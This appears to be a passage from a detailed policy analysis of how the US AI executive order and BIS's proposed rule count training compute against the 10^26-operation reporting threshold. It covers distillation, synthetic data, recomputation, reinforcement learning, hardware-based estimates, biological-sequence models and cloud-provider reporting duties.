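The most natural reading of section 4.2(b) gives the lowest total, since a person who asks how much computing a developer used to train a model usually means that model alone. A lawyer could argue for the highest total, because the student could not have learned what it did without the teacher, but a drafter who wanted that result would normally write it into the text. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a set of proposals for limiting advanced AI, includes a definition that counts the training of both the distilled model and the larger one that supplied its training material. Under that definition, the student in the example would total at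 least 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

The middle total is harder to dismiss under the proposed rule. If the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies its probabilities as they go, the work of both models is arguably part of the "process" by which the student learns. If the developer ran the teacher a month earlier and stored the results, the teacher's work looks more like preparing data, even though the arithmetic is the same and the student may well turn out the same too.

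Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways to use distillation as a loophole. A developer could train a powerful teacher model, keep it secret and sell only a student model below the threshold. Or it could start from a teacher below the threshold and obtain a student as capable as a model above the threshold.

The order and the proposed rule both covered the secret teacher. Neither made reporting depend on release. Section 4.2(b) applied to "any model", and the proposed rule applied to anyone conducting a large enough run. A developer could hide the teacher only by breaking the law, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that whether this would succeed depends on how thoroughly regulators check. Once notified about the teacher, BIS would also have sent the company questions about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to dual-use foundation models, and could have asked about the student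 then. Those questions would have worked less well if the student belonged to a different company, which might have trained it on answers bought from the teacher's owner.

Both texts leave a gap when the teacher model is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One would make a student model reportable whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which would not address this gap. The other would lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, for models made by distillation or related methods.

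There is little evidence for a factor of ten. Some of it concerns size, such as TinyBERT having 7.5 times fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT, an early language model. But a smaller student may be less capable, as with DistilBERT, which took about 3% of BERT's training compute and kept 97% of its capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos's chart shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^25. They cite larger savings for two related methods in reinforcement learning, including one in which a student matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, but those experiments did not involve large language models.

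### Synthetic data

A developer can also have one model write text and train another on it. Unlike distillation, this gives the new model only the finished text, without the first model's token probabilities. Generating the text can take a lot of computing. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o wrote. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took computing equal to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, and calls phi-4 a rather extreme case.

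If a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 operations on training and a quarter as many again on generating data, the total comes to 1.06 × 10^26. The article states that the order did not count synthetic data. The order doesn't mention synthetic data, but excluding it is probably the right reading, because generating data for a model is not training that model. The proposed rule supports the same result a little more firmly, because a model that generates text for another model isn't learning from data while it does so.

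The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a problem, something grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The model generates its own data as it learns. Those attempts seem to be part of the process in BIS's definition, since the model would have nothing to learn from without them.

In the staged example, suppose the developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so generating the attempts takes a quarter of the 4 × 10^25 operations, or 10^25. If the developer leaves those out as synthetic data generation, the total is 7 × 10^25 plus 3 × 10^25, or exactly 10^26. That doesn't meet the threshold, because both texts require more than 10^26.

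The grading may add further operations. The grader is often another AI model, called a reward model, which the developer has to train first. Epoch AI's article objects that the compute behind reward models goes uncounted. Under the proposed rule, a reward model is an AI model with its own training run, which would need a notice only if it exceeded 10^26 operations. Running the reward model to grade attempts is better seen as part of training the model it grades, although BIS wrote nothing specific about this.

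### Model expansion and inference

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a small trained model to make a larger one. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from nothing, because part of it already works. Suppose the small model took 6 × 10^25 operations and the work after expansion took 5 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos find it unclear whether the order would add the two. Under the wording of section 4.2(b), it should, because the larger model contains what the small one learned and so "was trained using" both amounts. Under the proposed rule, the work could again count as one run or two. The case for two is stronger here than in the earlier example, since the developer could say that the small and large models are different models.

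Adding the small model's training compute to the expanded model's would not account for the compute that expansion saves. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. Across several studies, the savings range from 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

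This remedy would count operations that the developer never performed. Expansion is one of many ways to train a model with fewer operations, and correcting the threshold for each of them would require constant revision and a lot of guesswork. The order allowed a blunter adjustment, because it required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. If training became twice as efficient, the Secretary could halve the threshold for everyone.

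Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. More compute during inference can make up for less during training, for instance if the model tries a problem a hundred times and picks the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about 99% of the training compute. They therefore want to convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training, so that a model trained with 10^24 operations could count as one trained with 10^26.

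Pistillo and Villalobos describe the order as unclear about inference, but neither the order nor the proposed rule leaves much room to count it as training. Answering a customer's question does not train a model, and in the proposed rule's terms the model is not learning from data. A practical reason to exclude inference is that the computing used per request depends on the user's settings and budget. The same model could be above the limit for one customer and below it for another, and the developer would not know which when its report was due. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement could be difficult, especially for mathematics and coding, where the trade-off between inference and training extends further and hundreds of smaller models might need to be considered.

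Epoch AI also points out in its article that a model with web search, a coding environment or access to databases can do things that it can't do alone, even though its training total stays the same. The order covered some of this through red-team results, which could reveal what a model did with tools, but only for models already covered because of their operation count.

### Models trained on biological sequences

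For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the order's interim threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. Biological sequences are strings of letters that describe molecules such as DNA and proteins. Models trained on them tend to be much smaller than general language models, and the general threshold would have covered none of them. At the price Heim and Koessler use for their $70 million estimate, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. They report that, as of July 2024, one biological model had an estimated total above the lower threshold, and no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

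The order defines neither "biological sequence data" nor "primarily". "Primarily" most obviously means more than half, but the share depends on how the data is counted. Some software splits DNA into single letters, and some groups six letters into one token. A dataset with three trillion letters of DNA and one trillion tokens of English is 75% biological if each letter is a token, but 33% if every six letters are.

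Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, pointed out another difficulty in its response to BIS. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* compares two models. In one, 60% of the training data is biological. In the other, the share is only 40%, but the developer used twice as much data overall. If the first model's dataset has 100 units, it contains 60 units of biological data and the second contains 80. The second model has seen a third more biology, yet only the first is "primarily" biological. (The comment says "biological synthesis data" throughout, where the order and the proposed rule say "sequence".)

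Encode Justice suggested two fixes and called both imperfect. Stating a percentage would make "primarily" precise, but it would catch the second model in the example only if BIS set the percentage at 40 or below. Limiting the total quantity of biological data would catch that model, but it would also catch some models unintentionally. For example, a general language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 3% of them biological, is trained on 900 billion biological tokens. That is more than the roughly 830 billion tokens a specialised model with 20 billion parameters needs to reach 10^23 operations.

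"Primarily" is even harder to apply when a model is trained in stages. Suppose a developer trains a general model on text with 5 × 10^24 operations, then trains it further on DNA with 2 × 10^23. Only about 4% of the total operations went into training on biological data, so the lower threshold in section 4.2(b) would not apply. Under a test based on training runs, it would apply if each stage counted as a separate run, because the second stage is entirely biological and uses twice the threshold number of operations. Counting stages separately, which weakens the general threshold, would therefore have strengthened the biological one.

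BIS never applied such a test. The binding text of the proposed rule contains only the threshold of 10^26, so Encode Justice was asking BIS to clarify a word that the binding text did not contain. In the background to the rule, BIS said it would address biological models "in a separate survey", but it gave no date for the survey and no reason for the separation. One possible reason is that BIS certified in the same notice that the rule would not significantly affect small entities. It based this on the view that everyone above the thresholds was a well-resourced technology company, which would have been hard to maintain with a threshold that cost $70,000 to reach.

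The separation could also have left a gap in the reporting of biological models. The order's interim conditions, including the 10^23 threshold, applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". If BIS had made the rule final before it issued the survey, a company could have argued that Commerce had defined its conditions and that they did not include biological models.

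## How far apart could two careful counts of the same model be?

A large training run involves too many operations to log one by one, so a developer has to estimate the total. An arithmetic count starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, while a hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and how long they ran. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a method. For the European Union's own threshold, the European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover both approaches in an annex on estimating training compute.

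A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, could have a total anywhere from 4.8 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^26 operations, depending on the choices below. The totals that a careful person could defend span a narrower range, but they still fall on both sides of the 10^26 threshold.

### The arithmetic count

A language model consists mostly of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Each parameter is roughly the strength of one connection between an input and an output. To run a token through a layer, the computer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to the running total for its output. This step, the forward pass, takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

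The computer then works out how to adjust the parameters, in what engineers call the backward pass. It starts from the error in the model's prediction and moves back through the layers, making two calculations in each. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. The other finds how much each input to the layer contributed, which the computer has to know before it can do the same for the previous layer. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to both methods from 2022, each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, which makes six for every token:

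training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. For the example model, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 4% below the threshold, so the developer would have nothing to report.

The formula is an approximation, and its result can be too low or too high. It leaves out the final step, changing the parameters, but this adds little work because developers usually do it once for a large batch of text. The formula also overcounts by including the embedding table, a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which the computer looks up instead of multiplying.

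In a small model, the embedding table can change the count substantially. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives a layer-by-layer count of about 7 × 10^18 operations for the original 2017 transformer, the design from which today's language models descend. Applying the short formula to all 213 million of that model's parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, and the embedding tables explain nearly all of the difference. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, they are usually a tiny share of the total.

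The more important omission for a large model is attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the same text. Part of attention's work multiplies numbers the model has just computed rather than parameters, so a formula based on parameters misses it. The missing work per token grows with the length of the text.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the short formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and the difference would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

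Erben and colleagues call 6% a small discrepancy and recommend the short formula in most cases. But adding 6% to the example model's count would bring it to 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would have to report. The multiplications in attention are plainly mathematical operations, so a developer this close to the threshold could not safely leave them out.

### Recomputation

The backward pass reuses many numbers from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers often discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them, a technique called recomputation or gradient checkpointing. Full recomputation repeats the entire forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight and the example model's total to 1.28 × 10^26.

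A developer can also repeat only part of the forward pass. For the example model, repeating one-eighth of it would bring the total to exactly 10^26, and repeating more would put it over the threshold.

A decent argument for leaving recomputation out is that it repeats calculations the computer has already done, so it adds nothing to the finished model. If two developers train identical models, the one whose chips have less memory may perform a third more operations, but the government has no more reason to worry about that developer's model.

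Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, take the opposite view. They want developers to count all the computing they actually use, including multiplications by zero if the hardware carries them out. They argue that industry guidance creates loopholes by excluding several kinds of work, including recomputation. This argument is weaker for recomputation than for some of their other examples, such as training a teacher model for distillation. Training a teacher makes the final model more capable, but shifting work into recomputation does not.

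The wording still favours counting recomputation. The order's definition covers "any mathematical operation", which includes repeated ones. The proposed rule applied to a training run "using" more than 10^26 operations, and a run that repeats its forward pass uses the repeated operations too. But neither text mentions recomputation, and a developer who left it out and reported 9.6 × 10^25 could have pointed out that people in the field normally state a model's training compute that way.

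### The hardware-based estimate

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training operations ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and must be the figure for the number format used in training. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for an earlier step to finish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%.

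Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Suppose the developer of the example model used 30,000 H100s for 94 days, which is about 2.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, they performed 9.6 × 10^25, the same as the arithmetic count.

An outsider might learn the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation. Assuming 30% utilisation gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and assuming 50% gives 1.2 × 10^26. The estimate crosses the threshold at just under 42%. Epoch AI prefers the arithmetic count for its database when it has the necessary details, because hardware-based estimates usually depend on an assumed utilisation.

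The developer can measure utilisation instead of guessing it, but how it does so affects the count. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, compares the number of tokens the cluster processes per second with the number it could process at peak speed. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which the developer normally takes from the six-operations formula. A count based on that utilisation figure then reproduces the arithmetic count, so agreement between the two methods is not an independent check.

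If the developer in the example uses recomputation and repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 1.28 × 10^26 operations, which is 53% of what they could have done at peak speed. Model FLOP utilisation is still 40%, because it excludes the repeated work. A developer could correctly state either percentage, but only a count based on 53% would lead to a report.

Software tools called profilers measure operations directly, but they can be very inaccurate, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide. They also miss some kinds of operation altogether.

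The two methods also treat abandoned work differently. Suppose training becomes unstable and the developer goes back to a saved copy of the model, repeating 5% of the run. The chips now perform about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, even without recomputation, but the finished model has learned from only 40 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches of training, while Casper and colleagues would count them. The order's phrase "was trained using" fits the lower total slightly better, since the discarded work did not affect the final parameters. The proposed rule measured a training run, which makes the discarded part harder to exclude.

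Erben and colleagues mostly recommend the hardware-based method for regulators, because it works for almost any training technique and companies tend to regard the details of their models and data as more sensitive than their utilisation. In their annex, however, they recommend calculating both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, a kind of average that is closer to the lower figure. For the example model, the harmonic mean of 9.6 × 10^25 and 1.28 × 10^26 is about 1.1 × 10^26. Averaging makes sense when two estimates contain unrelated errors. Here both figures are right and differ only in whether they include recomputation, so their average is not a correct count either with recomputation or without it.

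Epoch AI had enough information to use both methods on 23 real models, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues describe such results as comparable, which is fair for research. A factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the example model between 6.9 × 10^25 and 1.34 × 10^26 operations.

### One model, six totals

The table applies each choice to the example model. The rows for recomputation and peak speed leave out the extra 6% for attention.

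| Method | Calculation | Total | Did the order allow it? | Did the proposed rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each multiply-accumulate as one operation | 3 × parameters × tokens | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes, in Note 1 |
| Arithmetic count | 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic count plus attention | 6% more | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic count plus full recomputation | 8 × parameters × tokens | 1.28 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
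| Peak speed × time, ignoring utilisation | chips × time × peak speed | 2.4 × 10^26 | Arguably | Not expressly |
| The same, with a datasheet speed that assumes sparsity | twice the peak speed | 4.8 × 10^26 | Arguably | Not expressly |

The highest total is ten times the lowest. The two highest are the hardest to defend because they count operations that the chips could have performed. The order measures computing power in operations, and a chip performs none while it waits for data. The best support for these two totals in the order is section 4.2(b)'s phrase "a quantity of computing power", which could refer to the capacity that a developer tied up. Using the sparse speed is even harder to defend for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, because that speed applies only if the chips skip half the multiplications.

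The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), dropped the order's phrase "a quantity of computing power" and applied to runs "using more than" 10^26 operations. It used "theoretical maximum" and "without sparsity" only for clusters. This suggests that BIS wanted a theoretical figure for clusters and an actual one for training runs, although it did not say so. A company would have little reason to choose the higher figures anyway, since they could only create a duty to report. They are more likely to be used by mistake, for example by a lawyer working from a datasheet and a list of purchased chips.

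Without those two rows, the totals available under the order ranged from 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26, a factor of about 2.7. Note 1 removed the lowest and cut the factor to 1.33, but the example model could still fall on either side of the threshold.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The short formula works best for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer has to count only the parameters in the blocks that each token passes through. In some designs the number of active blocks varies from token to token, so the developer needs an average over the whole run. A hardware-based estimate avoids this difficulty because chips spend no time on blocks that a token skips. It still requires a utilisation figure, and a figure taken from a dense model may be too high, because sending tokens between chips that hold different blocks takes time.

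A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model by combining models it has already trained. Erben and colleagues ask how to count a combination of ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. For practicality, they recommend counting only the largest, though they concede that a developer could hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Adding the counts together seems the better reading of section 4.2(b), because the combined model "was trained using" all of those operations. With eleven such models, the sum would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, eleven times the count for the largest alone and a wider gap than any in the table.

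### Models that do fewer multiplications

Models whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 need few multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that for BitNet, one such design, the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. The count for a model the size of the example would then be about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

Erben and colleagues get the factor of 0.16 by comparing energy use. In the data they cite, a multiplication and an addition together use about 38 times as much energy in an ordinary model as the corresponding steps in BitNet, and 6 divided by 38 is about 0.16. But an addition that uses little energy is still one operation. Removing the multiplication from every multiply-accumulate would at most halve the count, giving a factor of about 3. The 0.16 figure is also hard to reconcile with their own recommendation to count the operations actually performed.

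### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the six-operations formula leaves out the two operations per parameter per token needed to generate the model's attempts. The developer may generate many more tokens than the model learns from, for example because it discards problems that the model always or never solves.

Suppose the developer of the example model adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 5 trillion tokens and learns from 1 trillion of them. Learning takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations and writing takes 4 × 10^24. Counting both stages of training together gives three possible totals:

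| What the developer counts after pre-training | Added operations | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 2.4 × 10^24 | 9.84 × 10^25 |
| Learning, and writing the attempts it used | 3.2 × 10^24 | 9.92 × 10^25 |
| Learning, and writing all the attempts | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.024 × 10^26 |

The middle row follows Erben and colleagues' annex, under which developers count work that depends on the current state of the model but may exclude outputs that never feed into an update of its parameters. Under BIS's definition, generating the discarded attempts is arguably part of training too, because the developer could not have known which ones to discard without generating them. This is less clear than it is for the attempts the model learned from.

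Hardware-based estimates are difficult here too. A model writes text one token at a time, and its chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually well below the level in pre-training. Applying the pre-training figure to the whole run would therefore overstate the total. The developer may also use 8-bit numbers for writing and 16-bit numbers for learning on the same chips. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, accepting that the result may be too high. On an H100, that could double the estimate for any work done in 16-bit numbers.

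Some later training is easier to count or too small to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning on human and machine preferences for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training compute. Even a large error in that estimate would barely change the total.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) warns that reasoning training could soon account for most of the training compute in frontier models. Epoch AI's estimates add up pre-training and post-training but leave out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues write that they know little about how companies carry out reinforcement learning for reasoning and would need more technical details to give definitive guidance. The six-operations formula is therefore becoming less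 reliable for the models that a reporting rule is meant to find.

### When the difference matters

For most models, all of these methods agree on whether the model is over the threshold. The totals in the six-row table range from half the arithmetic count to five times it. With the same utilisation, a dense model with an arithmetic count below 2 × 10^25 would be under the threshold in every row, and one above 2 × 10^26 would be over it in every row. If recomputation is the only open question, the result is uncertain only for arithmetic counts between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26.

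Llama 3.1 405B is a large model but falls well outside that narrower range. Full recomputation would raise its total from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 5.1 × 10^25, roughly half the 10^26 threshold. The total would come close to the threshold only if someone ignored utilisation altogether.

At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler use, the largest training runs would pass through the narrower range in about two and a half months and the wider one in about 20 months. On that trend, the counting method would matter only briefly for each leading developer.

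But developers do not train only the largest models they can. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed below the threshold, and backslashN quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov points out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest ones to have exceeded it. If a model below the threshold has an arithmetic count above 7.5 × 10^25, counting full recomputation would put it over.

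## Who made the estimate, and when?

The order and the proposed rule both relied on the developer's own count of training operations. The developer can count them better than anyone else because it knows its model's size, its training data and its chips' utilisation, but it also has to report if the count is above the reporting threshold. For foreign customers of American cloud companies, section 4.2(c) of the order relied instead on the cloud provider, which knows how many chips a customer rents but much less about what the customer does with them.

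A developer can calculate the total number of operations from the actual run after training, but beforehand it can only forecast the total, and the run may last longer than planned.

### The interim conditions

Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce what to require of companies, but imposed no duties on them directly. Until Commerce defined its own conditions, "the Secretary shall require compliance" for models and clusters above the order's interim thresholds, according to the text in the Federal Register. So a company with a model above 10^26 operations had to report once Commerce demanded it. The only such demand on the public record is a survey from January 2024.

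Commerce never replaced the interim conditions. In its September 2024 notice in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions and would update them "as appropriate". It asked for comments on "proposed updated collection parameters", which kept the figure of 10^26 for models but raised the minimum network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the new speed as a higher threshold. But BIS also proposed to drop the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, which would have brought in some clusters that the order left out.

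The interim condition for models fits badly with the reporting duty it was meant to trigger. Companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities", but the condition covered a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer has completed half of a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model has not yet been trained using more than 10^26, so the condition, taken literally, would exempt the developer until the run passed that threshold. Only companies that already had such a model would have to report their plans.

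The drafters can't have meant that, because section 4.2(a) expressly covers companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model. On the better reading, a planned model meets the condition if, once finished, it would be one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Section 4.2(c) uses the word "requires", which would have avoided the problem here because a model can require a certain amount of computing before anyone has trained it.

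On the better reading, the developer had to forecast the total number of training operations. The example model from the previous section has a planned total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations on 40 trillion tokens. If the model is still improving after those 40 trillion tokens, the developer may continue training. The total would pass 10^26 at about 41.7 trillion tokens, after four more days on the same 30,000 chips. The order did not specify how soon a developer had to report a change like this.

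### The January 2024 survey

BIS issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. The same day, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin, reported a talk that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had given at an event of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, Raimondo described the survey as requiring companies to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety results. Her description includes no threshold, so read literally it would cover a student's model trained on a single chip.

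BIS chose which companies received the survey. It later described them as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models", a description based on the order's definition and not on a number of operations. BIS therefore did not need a count of training operations to choose them, but a recipient probably needed one to decide which of its models to include. A company that BIS had overlooked would have received no survey, however many operations it had used in training.

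BIS has not explained how it identified the companies. In its tracker of the order's implementation, Stanford HAI noted that Commerce "has not shared which companies are required to comply". Partly for that reason, it rated the reporting duty as "in progress", although the White House had declared it implemented. The tracker, last updated in June 2024, records no action on Commerce's task of defining its own technical conditions.

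Accounts of the survey's questions are brief and differ slightly. Akin lists the amount of computing power used, who owned the data fed to the model, and details of safety testing. The order covered ownership of a model's weights, not its data, and mentioned amounts of computing power only for clusters. Either Akin's list is imprecise or the survey went beyond the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet published three days later, mentions "vital information, especially AI safety test results", and large computing clusters. Mayer Brown concluded only in September, after reading the proposed rule, that the fact sheet apparently referred to the survey.

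The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published the questionnaire or any instructions for counting operations, though recipients may have received some. In a sample survey attached to its regulations, BIS includes general instructions and a glossary among the usual sections, but warns that there is "no set template to follow". BIS's paperwork for its general survey programme describes a signed letter to each company and a fact sheet on the information required. A glossary entry could have settled whether a multiply-accumulate was one operation or two, eight months before Note 1 did so in public. Without one, two recipients could have counted operations differently for the same kind of model, each with a defensible reading of the order.

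It is also unclear whether companies had to keep their answers up to date. The order required information "on an ongoing basis". But under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have reported "any additions, updates, or changes to the information since the survey", which suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not been collecting updates. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). If the survey was conducted only once, a company that began planning a very large run in March 2024 may never have been asked about it.

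### What BIS knew about models above the threshold

BIS had the survey answers by September 2024, but its public statements about models relied on an outside source. It cited a page that Epoch AI had published in April for its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Confidentiality may explain this, because BIS could not reveal what a company had told it. The statement also covers only models "in use", so it could be true even if a model still in training was above the threshold.

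BIS's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds is just as hard to interpret. It combines models and clusters, so all 15 could have owned large clusters but had no model above 10^26 operations. The range is oddly wide for an agency that had just surveyed the industry. BIS may have been protecting its respondents, or unsure which of them were above the thresholds.

BIS estimated that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks per quarter for one person. BIS gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of that time, if any, was for counting operations. The paperwork alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer a lower count, because a few hundred hours of staff time cost very little compared with renting 30,000 chips for 94 days, which comes to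 about $120 million at the price Heim and Koessler use. A developer would more likely have worried about handing over its plans and security arrangements.

### The test for cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) had a different purpose and legal basis. Biden reported it to Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as part of the response to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, in a letter printed as *House Document 118-75* (White House, 2023). The concern was that foreign attackers might rent American computers to train models that would help them break into other systems.

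The order's interim test for foreign customers' runs also required a cluster that met the speed threshold, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The 30,000 H100s in the example reach only about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have trained the example model on them and stayed outside the test, even with full recomputation counted, which brings the total to 1.28 × 10^26 operations.

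The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. The proposal omitted the order's thresholds and left the technical conditions to later "interpretive rules", which Commerce could revise as the technology changed. It suggested that the conditions might include the computing used "to pre-train the model". Under that wording, a provider could have ignored reinforcement learning and other later stages, which BIS expressly counted as training in its September proposal.

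The cloud proposal also repeated the order's definitions of floating-point and integer operations, including the words "or assignment", but its list of things to report used the phrase "computational operations (e.g., integer operations or floating-point operations)". BIS's September proposal kept only the second wording.

A provider would have had to report within 15 days of a covered transaction, or of having "knowledge" of one. BIS defined knowledge broadly to include awareness of a "high probability" that something was true or would happen, and it could infer that awareness from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts". A provider that chose not to ask what its largest foreign customer was doing could not have used its ignorance as an excuse.

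The report had to give the "estimated number" of operations in the run, its expected start and completion dates, the type of chip (garbled in the text as "the primary AI used in the training run accelerators") and the customer's practices for protecting the model's weights. The provider had to certify that all this, including the estimate, was "true, correct, and complete". If the provider later learned that the report had been wrong when filed, it had 15 days to send a corrected one.

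In one of BIS's examples of the rule, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, with specifications below the technical conditions. The transaction becomes reportable when, after training starts, "adjustments in the training procedure" or new insights about the model's capabilities give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet those conditions.

### What a provider can see

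A cloud provider knows from its billing records which chips a customer rented and for how long. But like any outsider, it would have to guess the utilisation, and the example model falls below the threshold at 30% and above it at 50%.

The bill also doesn't show how many models the customer trained. The customer could use thirty thousand chips for three months to train one large model, to train a dozen smaller ones, or to answer users' questions. A provider that monitored power use and network traffic could probably tell training from other work, but that data would not show whether the customer had started from a model trained elsewhere. If the customer split the work evenly between two providers, each would see only its own half, about 4.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation.

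In comments to BIS on its October 2023 export controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that BIS would have to decide how to identify the development of large models on cloud platforms. CSET also warned that Chinese customers might hide their location or identity, and that a provider might then not realise it had a foreign customer.

The cloud proposal partly avoided the need for an exact count, because it covered any transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The chips in the example were capable of 2.4 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, so they could train a model with 10^26. Under this wording, the theoretical capacity of the rented chips is a sensible basis for deciding whether to report, even though it is a poor measure of what a run used. BIS also asked the public to suggest "Red Flags" that would create a presumption that a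 customer was training such a model, and a large enough rental would have been an obvious candidate.

The penalties would have encouraged providers to report doubtful cases. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for the $120 million rental would have been $240 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

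None of this applied to American customers. If an American developer trained a model on rented chips, its provider might have had to report the cluster but would not have had to estimate the operations in the run.

### The proposed rule's procedure

Under the September proposal, each company would have assessed for itself whether it had to report. The rule would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which included American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the country. They would have had to email BIS if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months.

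BIS set 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October as the dates for these notices. Each notice would cover everything planned for the next six months, so a 15 April notice would extend to 15 October. Because the notices were due every three months, BIS would normally have heard about a run twice before it began.

Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) reads the notices as "both backward- and forward-looking", covering the past quarter and the next two. BIS's background discussion supports that reading, but the binding text is less clear. It requires a notice from anyone who "engages in, or plans" a covered run, but its description of the notice's contents specifies only activities "planned in the six months following notification".

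The difference would matter for a run that started at short notice. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer could decide on such a run in late April, finish it in June and have no plans for another. Under Skadden's reading, it would have to send a notice on 15 July. A lawyer relying on the binding text could argue that the developer had nothing left to identify, although BIS would surely have rejected the argument.

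After a notice, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. If a filing was incomplete, BIS would have told the company, which would have had 14 days to resubmit it. The company would have had seven days to answer questions clarifying its earlier answers, though it could have asked for more time.

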